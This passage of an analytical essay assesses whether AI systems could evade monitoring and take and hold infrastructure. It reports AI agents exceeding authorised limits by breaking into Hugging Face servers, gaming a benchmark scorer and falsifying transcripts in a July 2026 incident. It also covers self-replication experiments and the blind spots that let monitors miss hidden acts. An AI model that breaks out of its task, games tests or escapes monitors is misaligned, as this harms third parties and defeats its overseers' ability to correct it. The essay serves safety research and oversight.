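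Google's figures measure propensity. Researchers have to test capability separately, by asking a model to keep certain things out of its reasoning and measuring how often it succeeds. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its reasoning than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### Whether the watchers would have caught it

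After AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, companies moved quickly to lock down their systems. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities.

Testers measure detection by planting bad behaviour and counting how much of it the monitors flag. *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's spring assessment of four AI companies, reports a catch rate above 80% in artificial scenarios and 44 documented incidents of misalignment. The catch rate is more useful for judging concealment because testers know how many cases they planted, while the number of real incidents beyond those 44 is unknown.

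A monitor's flag catches a bad act only if somebody responds to it. If a monitor flags 80% of bad acts, staff read half of the flags, and they correctly interpret three-quarters of what they read, the company catches 30% of the bad acts. Staff can start to read fewer flags or misinterpret more of them without any change to the software. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described people reviewing an agent's output less critically as the agent proved useful, and losing track of what it had done.

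### Repeated acts and shared blind spots

An AI system that took and held infrastructure would have to do many things that someone might notice. Let p be the chance of catching each act and n the number of acts. If each detection is independent of the others, the chance that the whole run goes unnoticed is

U = (1 − p)^n.

If an operation takes 50 acts and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So even poor monitoring would probably catch a long operation, provided each act gives it a separate chance to do so.

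But the chances may not be separate. A monitor that misses one unauthorised payment because it does not cover the payment system will miss the next payment too. Let β be the chance that the monitor is blind to the whole kind of act. Then

U = β + (1 − β)(1 − p)^n.

If β is 30%, the chance that the run goes unnoticed rises from 8% to about 35%. Improving p or waiting for more acts then makes very little difference, because neither affects the first term.

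| Acts and catch rate | No blind spot | 30% chance of a blind spot | 10% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 acts, 5% each | 8% | 35% | 17% |
| 50 acts, 10% each | 0.5% | 30% | 10% |
| 100 acts, 5% each | 0.6% | 30% | 11% |

Doubling the catch rate for each act lowers the middle column from 35% to 30%. Cutting the chance of a blind spot to 10% lowers it to 17%.

Suppose a monitor has a 35% chance of missing a run. Adding a second monitor of the same quality lowers the chance that both miss it to 35% of 35%, or about 12%, if their misses are independent. If the two have the same blind spots, perhaps because they run on the same model or read the same logs, the chance stays at 35%.

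Monitors that catch 80% of planted cases might have an 80% chance of catching any act, in which case three acts in a row would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. Or they might always catch four of the five kinds of act tested and never the fifth, in which case three acts of the fifth kind would always go unnoticed. The average catch rate can't be used to tell these cases apart, so testers should also publish results for each kind of act.

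Blind spots can last a long time. Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological misuse rather than agents acting on their own, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could conceal its actions. It does show that a company with an extensive safety programme can believe for most of a year that a safeguard is working when part of it is missing. The commentary also describes a case in which nobody was monitoring unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and p is zero for a monitor that does not cover an agent.

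The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a model chooses which acts to attempt. A model that misbehaved only when it was confident of going undetected would be caught much less often than testers had measured on cases they picked themselves.

### What an absence of detections shows

If monitors find nothing, the AI system may have behaved well or hidden its actions. The more likely the monitors were to detect hidden actions, the more reassuring it is that they found none.

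Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will make 50 hidden attempts over a month, and a 90% chance that it will make none. The month passes with no detections. With the 5% catch rate and no blind spot, the 10% falls to about 0.8%. With a 30% chance of a blind spot, it falls only to about 3.8%. Another year without detections would help little, because this evidence alone can never lower the figure below about 3.2%. By then, almost all the remaining probability of hidden attempts would come from the case where the monitors cannot detect them, however long they run. Warning levels that rise with the number of observed incidents have the same weakness.

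One approach is to show that the model could not have concealed its actions even if it had tried. Anthropic takes this approach in the first claim of its August report, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It had rated that risk "very low" in its previous report.

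Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but that this level was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

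If limited capability is what makes the risk low, the reviewers' agreement applies only to models no more capable than those Anthropic assessed. A more capable model would need a new argument, even if its record was equally clean. Anthropic concedes part of this in its list of limitations, which includes the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

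Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but could not look for incidents that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Planted cases and independent records

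To learn whether an absence of alerts means good behaviour, testers have to find out what the monitors would miss. The most direct way is to plant cases of bad behaviour, and the variety of cases matters more than the number. If testers plant 150 cases of one kind, they will learn the catch rate for that kind quite precisely but nothing about any other. If they instead plant five cases of each of 30 kinds, and the monitors catch at least one of every kind, they can be 95% confident that the monitors would miss entirely fewer than about 10% of kinds. But that holds only if the 30 kinds are a fair sample of what a model might do, and testers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

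Independent records can reveal some actions that testers did not think to check for. A cloud provider's bills, a bank's payment records and a network operator's logs are all kept outside the agent's working environment, so an agent that altered its own logs would create a mismatch with them. It is important that the agent cannot access these independent records, because falsified records were among the problems in the incidents of July 2026.

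Investigators can also use two independent searches to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose a company's monitors find 20 problems in a batch of runs, and outsiders working from separate records find 10. If four of the outsiders' 10 are also on the company's list, that suggests the monitors find about 40% of all problems, so the total would be around 50. The two lists together contain 26, so about 24 would remain undiscovered. If both searches tend to miss the same problems, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

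Earlier in the year, METR made a similar but rougher inference in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour that came to light anyway, so METR doubted the assessment's sensitivity and thought more might remain undetected.

### What outside investigators can establish

Outside investigators help most when they can see what the company sees and don't depend on it to choose the evidence. In practice, they have had to trade access against freedom to publish. For the October review, METR had little access but published without redactions. In November, it had much better access for a study of a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR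 had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers would then learn what a better-informed person concluded but could not check most of the reasoning. That check matters when judging whether an AI could conceal its actions, because someone with a different background might easily see a blind spot that the company and its investigators share. But detailed accounts of monitoring failures can help people defeat the monitors, so some secrecy is justified even apart from competitive concerns.

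### Signals visible from outside a company

*Signals in the Noise*, a June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues, asked how much people could detect with no access to a company at all. It applied open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to AI systems outside human control. The researchers interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, digital investigation and AI safety, and identified 12 traces that such a system might leave. They rated each trace by how feasible it is to monitor and how valuable it would be for detection. These are six of them:

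| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needed | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the extent of what a system did | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other infrastructure | Low, but high if regulators grant access to data | High |
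| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |

The first of these already has a working example. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, though this may partly reflect more people using agents and more interest in posting such cases. The incidents amount to about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this is not the rate in ordinary use, because people are more likely to post a conversation when something strange happens in it. The collection also contains mostly failed concealment, because a user who was successfully deceived would have had nothing to post.

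Damage can expose an AI system's actions when monitoring has missed them. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. *Signals in the Noise* treats this as a typical case of trouble that arises only after deployment, when an agent works inside an institution under conditions that nobody tested. Customers were bound to notice the outage, but they would not have had such a sign if the agent had used spare computing power and left the service running.

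For the combined threshold, the most relevant trace in the table is the appearance of copies on other infrastructure, which is also the hardest for outsiders to monitor. The study calls open-source methods "complementary, not primary" and states that they cannot by themselves detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Its authors had no confirmed case of loss of control on which to test the methods, and they expect outsiders to see less as more agents run on their owners' machines instead of in the cloud.

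Cloud providers and companies that sell access to models hold much of the missing information, such as billing anomalies and traffic between agents and the models they run on. According to the study, most of these companies do not currently monitor for AI safety risks. It recommends formal arrangements for sharing this data with independent monitors, and long-term funding for those monitors from outside the AI industry.

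## Testing whether an AI system can take and hold infrastructure

Even if an AI system went unnoticed, it would still need to be able to take over machines and keep running on them. Researchers test this either by dividing the job into steps and measuring how often a model completes each one, or by letting an agent attempt the whole job on machines they have prepared. The best-known results are about computing infrastructure, and they cover taking over a machine much more thoroughly than holding it.

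### RepliBench and other early tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, wants to detect AI systems' ability to replicate themselves early because the consequences might be hard to reverse. It thinks the harm could range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

In 2025 the institute published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests for this ability. It divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying weights out of where they are stored, setting up on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and ran five leading models on them. The main score, pass@10, is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in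 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

Pass@10 is a generous measure. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of single attempts has a pass@10 of 50%. Suppose that replication requires one task from each of the four domains and that a model has a pass@10 of 50% on each task. It would complete all four about 6% of the time with ten tries at each, but only about once in 50,000 with one try at each. An agent can retry a failed file copy without consequence, but a bank that has rejected several false identities will probably check the next one more closely.

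The models could start servers at cloud companies, write self-spreading programs and copy weights out past simple security. They did worst on the less forgiving tasks, struggling to pass companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

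*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the success rate AISI measured for self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI saw no model attempt self-replication spontaneously during those evaluations.

RepliBench scored each task separately, so a high score did not show that a model could do the tasks in sequence. In another 2025 experiment, researchers tested a longer sequence but gave the model direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of these trials.

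Definitions of replication also vary. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades models on replication and persistence, counts copying a file as self-replication whether the copy is made on the same machine or a neighbouring one. It treats copying to a neighbouring machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. A claim that a model "can self-replicate" could refer to either kind of copying.

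### The Palisade study

In May 2026 Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence, including the break-in. Palisade instructed an agent to break into a server, copy a complete AI system onto it and confirm that the copy worked, then left the agent to work without help.

Palisade's team deliberately made the targets weak, giving each one a single easy flaw of a common type and leaving the machine's login details where an agent that exploited the flaw would find them. The targets had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers. They also had the specialised chips needed to run a large model, which most servers lack. The instruction named the target, so the agent did not have to search for one.

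The team ran over 1,000 experiments. Open-weight models copied their own weights and scaffolding. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. The table gives results for an agent's first target. The middle two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

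| Model | Full access to the target | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
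| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |

Refusals lowered some of these rates considerably but were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third stage. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less. The rates that exclude refusals are therefore the better guide to capability.

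Most of the rates come from a few dozen runs each. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, but they did different jobs. GPT-5.4 had to install a model with more than four times as many parameters, and it worked alone, while the Qwen model could hand the copying to a second agent. The equal rates therefore don't establish that the much smaller Qwen model already matches GPT-5.4, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes it.

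The model installed on the target also matters. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the new machine ran Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. If those rates held for the next target, Opus would start a chain of two copies about 15% of the time, and every later copy would depend on the weaker model. An escaped closed model that relied on open weights would spread models less capable than itself.

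### Where the chain breaks

Palisade recorded eight milestones in each run, four for getting into the target and four for copying. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead without refusing in 47 runs.

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found the application | 45 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 72% |
| Logged in | 31 | 66% |
| Gained full access | 30 | 64% |
| Located the model files | 12 | 26% |
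| Copied the weights | 9 | 19% |
| Started the model | 9 | 19% |
| Copy answered requests | 9 | 19% |

The largest drop-off in successful runs came after the break-in, between gaining full access and locating the model files. An agent that had taken over the machine was supposed to launch a second agent to do the copying. In 15 of the 30 runs with full access, the second agent never started. If it had always started, and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, 18 runs would have produced a working copy, or 38% instead of 19%.

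This weakness comes partly from the scaffolding, so somebody could fix it without training a better model. Palisade did not optimise its software for any of the open-weight models. It attributes most failures after the handover to agents running out of working memory or to file transfers timing out. The 19% therefore measures one model in one set-up and is probably not the most that model could achieve.

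Each newer Claude model generally got further before failing. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs, started the model in 26 and got an answer from it in six. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29. The targets were easy enough that even Opus 4 always got in, so the test could not have detected any improvement in hacking. The rise from 6% to 81% reflects a better ability to install and run a model on an unfamiliar machine.

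### Three hops across four machines

Palisade tested whether replicas could copy themselves in turn, because a working copy that cannot do so leaves defenders with only one extra machine to clean. With Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of runs produced a working copy on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

The team restarted each stage from a saved copy that had worked, so each rate covers only one stage. Multiplying the rates implies that about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three stages without these restarts. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not necessarily mean that copies got worse with each generation.

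Palisade also ran a chain without restarts on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. The agent broke into the next machine, copied its weights, scaffolding and instruction there, and started the replica, which then did the same. Three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. Palisade then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could have continued.

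This run shows that an open-weight model small enough for a single data-centre chip can pass through several machines unaided, but not how often it would do so. If the model succeeded at each hop 33% of the time, as it did against the first target, it would complete three hops in about one attempt in 27. The machines were also arranged in a line, with one target for each copy, so the reproduction number could not exceed one. The run is therefore no evidence that a population of copies would grow.

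*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that the main bottleneck to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable servers that have suitable chips and are vulnerable enough for current open-weight models to hack. Palisade did not test this step. Copying and running Qwen3.5-122B also means moving about 119 gigabytes and then using the chips heavily, which would stand out at a law firm but might look routine at an AI company.

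### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

If replicators need data-centre chips, defenders know which machines to watch. Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran several separate experiments for Anthropic to test whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. They published the study on 12 October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

In one experiment, researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box could hold the whole model, so each ran a small piece of it. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, notes that people divided up and installed the model, so the experiment did not test whether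 an AI system could do this.

The 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Assuming an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to set up its next copy, the writing alone would take about three days at that speed. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a replicator on such devices would take days to double.

Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up an AI system on hardware it had not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B got another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary computer worms cannot figure out unfamiliar devices this way, so their developers have to prepare for each type beforehand.

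Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for later copies. Success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models' weights did not change, so a test of a single fresh agent could greatly underestimate what its tenth generation could do.

The replication trials used eight connected cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were cut off from the internet by a firewall. An agent started on one machine with instructions to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight machines in four of five trials and onto seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Five trials are too few for a precise estimate,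 since four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

### Simplifications and criticism

Zhou and Freeman describe the replication results as an upper bound on real-world success because the machines had an open connection that required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it.

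That last simplification matters most for control. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator spread over cheap devices would have no central point to shut off. In their trials, switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, because the replicator's copies ran a small model and none of the small models could complete the cycle alone.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the researchers had told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more receptive and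 took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right about hacking and agency, and right that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. But the trials were a useful test of one difficult step, getting a model to run on a machine after an agent has reached it. The Palisade results suggest that many agents fail at this step. The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's presentation of the work than to the measurements. Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

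Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One informal trial proves little, but it illustrates the trade-off for a replicator on household devices. A model that fits on one device may be too unreliable to spread, while a more capable one has to be divided among many devices, which makes it very slow.

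In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary malware already spreads through such devices. 量子位 reports the study's calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but its total computing power would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At the cloud prices Palisade quotes, anyone could rent that many chips for $100 to $160 an hour, so the danger would lie mainly in how hard the copies were to remove.

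### What these tests leave out

The replication rate against weak targets is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then installing a working copy. For Opus 4.6 these were 97% and 83%, for an overall rate of 81%. If the same agent got into well-defended machines only 1% of the time and copied itself as reliably once inside, the overall rate would fall to about 0.8%. A thousand attempts would then produce about eight copies and 992 failures, many of which might leave a record. The tests provide good evidence about the 83% copying rate but almost none about the chance of getting into defended systems.

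The agents also never had to pay for anything. Palisade estimates that a machine able to run the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would cost $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A thousand copies would cost around $1 million a month. They would have to earn or steal that money and pass the identity checks that the models in RepliBench failed. An agent that used other people's machines without permission could avoid both the rent and the identity checks, but the owners would have a reason to remove it as soon as they noticed it.

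Every agent in the Palisade and Anthropic replication trials was instructed to replicate, so the results measure capability, not propensity. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Propensity can therefore vary about a hundredfold with circumstances.

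The largest gap in testing is persistence. Palisade's chain lasted less than three hours, and nobody tried to remove the copies. RepliBench included persistence tasks, but they tested setting up an agent to run for a long time, which is different from keeping it running while someone tries to remove it. To measure how well copies survive removal attempts, testers would have to let a security team hunt for them and record how long each one lasted.

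Such a test would need a lot of running time. Suppose defenders remove copies at a constant rate. If testers observe the copies for a combined time T and see no removals, they can be 95% confident that the mean survival time is at least about T/3. Watching 20 copies for three hours each, or 60 hours in total, would support a mean survival time of only about 20 hours. Showing a mean of at least ten days would take 30 copy-days without a removal, for example ten copies observed for three days each.

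Even that result would hold only while the removal rate stayed constant, which is unlikely if defenders learn from each copy they catch. Showing that a system can hold infrastructure for months requires a test that runs for months, or at least one that gives defenders time to study a captured copy and search again. Testers should also let defenders wipe and rebuild machines, and count a copy as having persisted if it returns afterwards.

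### Disrupting critical infrastructure and running it

An AI agent's success at replicating itself is weak evidence that it could control critical infrastructure. Power stations and waterworks use industrial control systems, which are computers that open valves, switch power lines and keep temperatures and pressures within limits. An agent that entered a utility's office network might still have no way to reach these systems, and one that did reach them would need to understand the physical process they control.

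Disrupting a service is generally easier than running one. A power grid's operator has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, even when demand jumps or a generator breaks. There are many more ways to upset that balance than to maintain it, and an attacker who wants a blackout can fail repeatedly as long as one attempt succeeds.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the difference between taking and holding infrastructure can be. An attacker with a 5% chance of success at each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Suppose an AI system running the grid makes one important decision every five minutes and gets 99.9% of them right. It would get through a day without a mistake about 75% of the time, but a 30-day month only about 0.02% of the time. Real operators survive mistakes because they have reserves, backups and colleagues who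 can correct them. An AI system that had taken the grid against its owners' wishes would have lost the help of those colleagues, and possibly the reserves and backups too.

The same difference appears on a small scale in the replication tests. GPT-5 gained full access to the target in 96% of its runs, which would usually be enough to delete everything on the machine, but it never got a model working there. A test of critical infrastructure that reported only whether an agent had "gained control" would not show whether the agent could use the system or only break it.

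Physical equipment adds other obstacles. Automatic protection disconnects lines and generators when readings leave safe limits. This prevents damage, but an AI system that operates the grid clumsily could soon black it out. Staff can also sometimes bypass the computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but they couldn't hold the grid. The utilities restored power within hours, largely by sending people to operate switches by hand.

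A test on a simulated plant should therefore score at least four abilities separately:

- reaching the control system from the utility's ordinary network
- interrupting the service
- keeping the service within safe limits for days, through changes in demand and equipment faults
- continuing to do so while staff try to take back control, including by hand

Some runs should start with the agent already inside the control system. Otherwise an agent that failed at the network stage would score zero on every later stage, even though it might run the plant competently if a utility had given it access. That case is realistic. A utility that uses AI to operate equipment would supply the access, the training and a record of good decisions, so the system would only need to resist removal.

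Testers should also compare the agents with experienced engineers on the same simulation. If the engineers also fail, the simulation may be unrealistic. If an agent succeeds, the result applies mainly to the simulated plant, because real sites differ in age, equipment and undocumented repairs.

Anyone applying the combined threshold to critical infrastructure has to decide whether "holding" it requires the ability to run it. An AI system that could black out a city each time somebody tried to remove it might keep its position without operating anything. Persisting and causing repeated blackouts would take less capability than running a grid but more than causing one blackout. The threat would be limited because the system's own machines also need electricity, so it would be most credible from a system with copies outside the blackout area.

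## Applying the threshold to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the working systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test. Replication tests, by contrast, use machines that researchers have prepared. The agents' actions are unusually well documented, so this is a good case for trying out the combined threshold. Most of the facts come from a technical report by OpenAI and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff conducted that investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

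### How the incident unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

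About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI had no plans to release this model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI tested both models without the safeguards it uses in its products to measure their full ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared software repository, asking other agents for a missing file |
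| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository; around this time an internal team notices messages and unapproved internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the repository; an alert leads staff to the evaluation, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agent traffic knocks out the repository; OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the repository and resumes testing |
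| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
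| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster; OpenAI receives an alert and stops the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and announces this the next day |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate each one. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others.

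Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

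Neither company's defences stopped most of the attacking agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them all stopped at once. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. By the time Hugging Face cut off access the next day, activity had already fallen sharply.

### Self-direction

Nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and their instructions allowed them to use only the named weakness. Many understood they were exceeding those limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." No developer or user had set or approved the intermediate aim of breaking into Hugging Face, so it meets the definition of self-direction.

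The agents' final aim came from the test. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agents with either motive were trying to game a score. Even on 19 July, when agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters, they used their access to take over parts of the test, and one captured a flag.

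A wish to pass does not explain why some agents ran experiments that would probably end their own run and fail their own task, to get results that might help others. One received permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Accepting a loss like this is one of the stronger signs of self-direction, but there is also a simpler explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. The experiments are also evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, at least in the agents that volunteered.

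Very few agents acted on their doubts. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined in. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The case meets most of the conditions for evidence of self-direction. The agents had no approval in their instructions for the aim, their action went well beyond the task, and many of them knew it. However, people did not read the full record, because it was far too long. There is also little evidence that the agents chose their own ends, although they did choose the means.

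### Concealment

The time the agents went unnoticed depends on which events mark its start and end.

| From | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First note to other agents, 12 May | Alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, 19 July | 68 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | The same alert | 11.5 days |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | About 2 days |
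| First commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, 20 July | About 9 days |

The 68 days are a poor measure of the agents' ability to hide, because OpenAI's staff saw parts of the activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages between agents. Its staff had enough evidence to investigate further but did not connect it.

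The agents were also conspicuous, since their traffic crashed the repository and they wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If so, the agents went unnoticed mainly because nobody had applied an available monitoring method to these tests.

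The agents falsified some records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts METR examined, or over 7%, contained outputs that did not match what the computer had done. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, meant to fool the automated scorer. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their records, but METR had seen no attempt succeed by 13 July.

The OpenAI and METR investigations differ on how much the falsification mattered. OpenAI says no falsification attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR says the falsified outputs appeared in the transcripts its investigators read, so a technique meant to fool a scorer could also mislead a person. METR could not rule out larger falsifications, which would have been harder to spot.

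Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. The incident is therefore better evidence of weak monitoring than of strong concealment, though it does show that agents can go unnoticed for over a week without trying very hard. In a representative example of the most severe cases the investigation found, however, an agent attached a misleading description to a malicious code change (Greenblatt, 2026).

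### Access gained and control held

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

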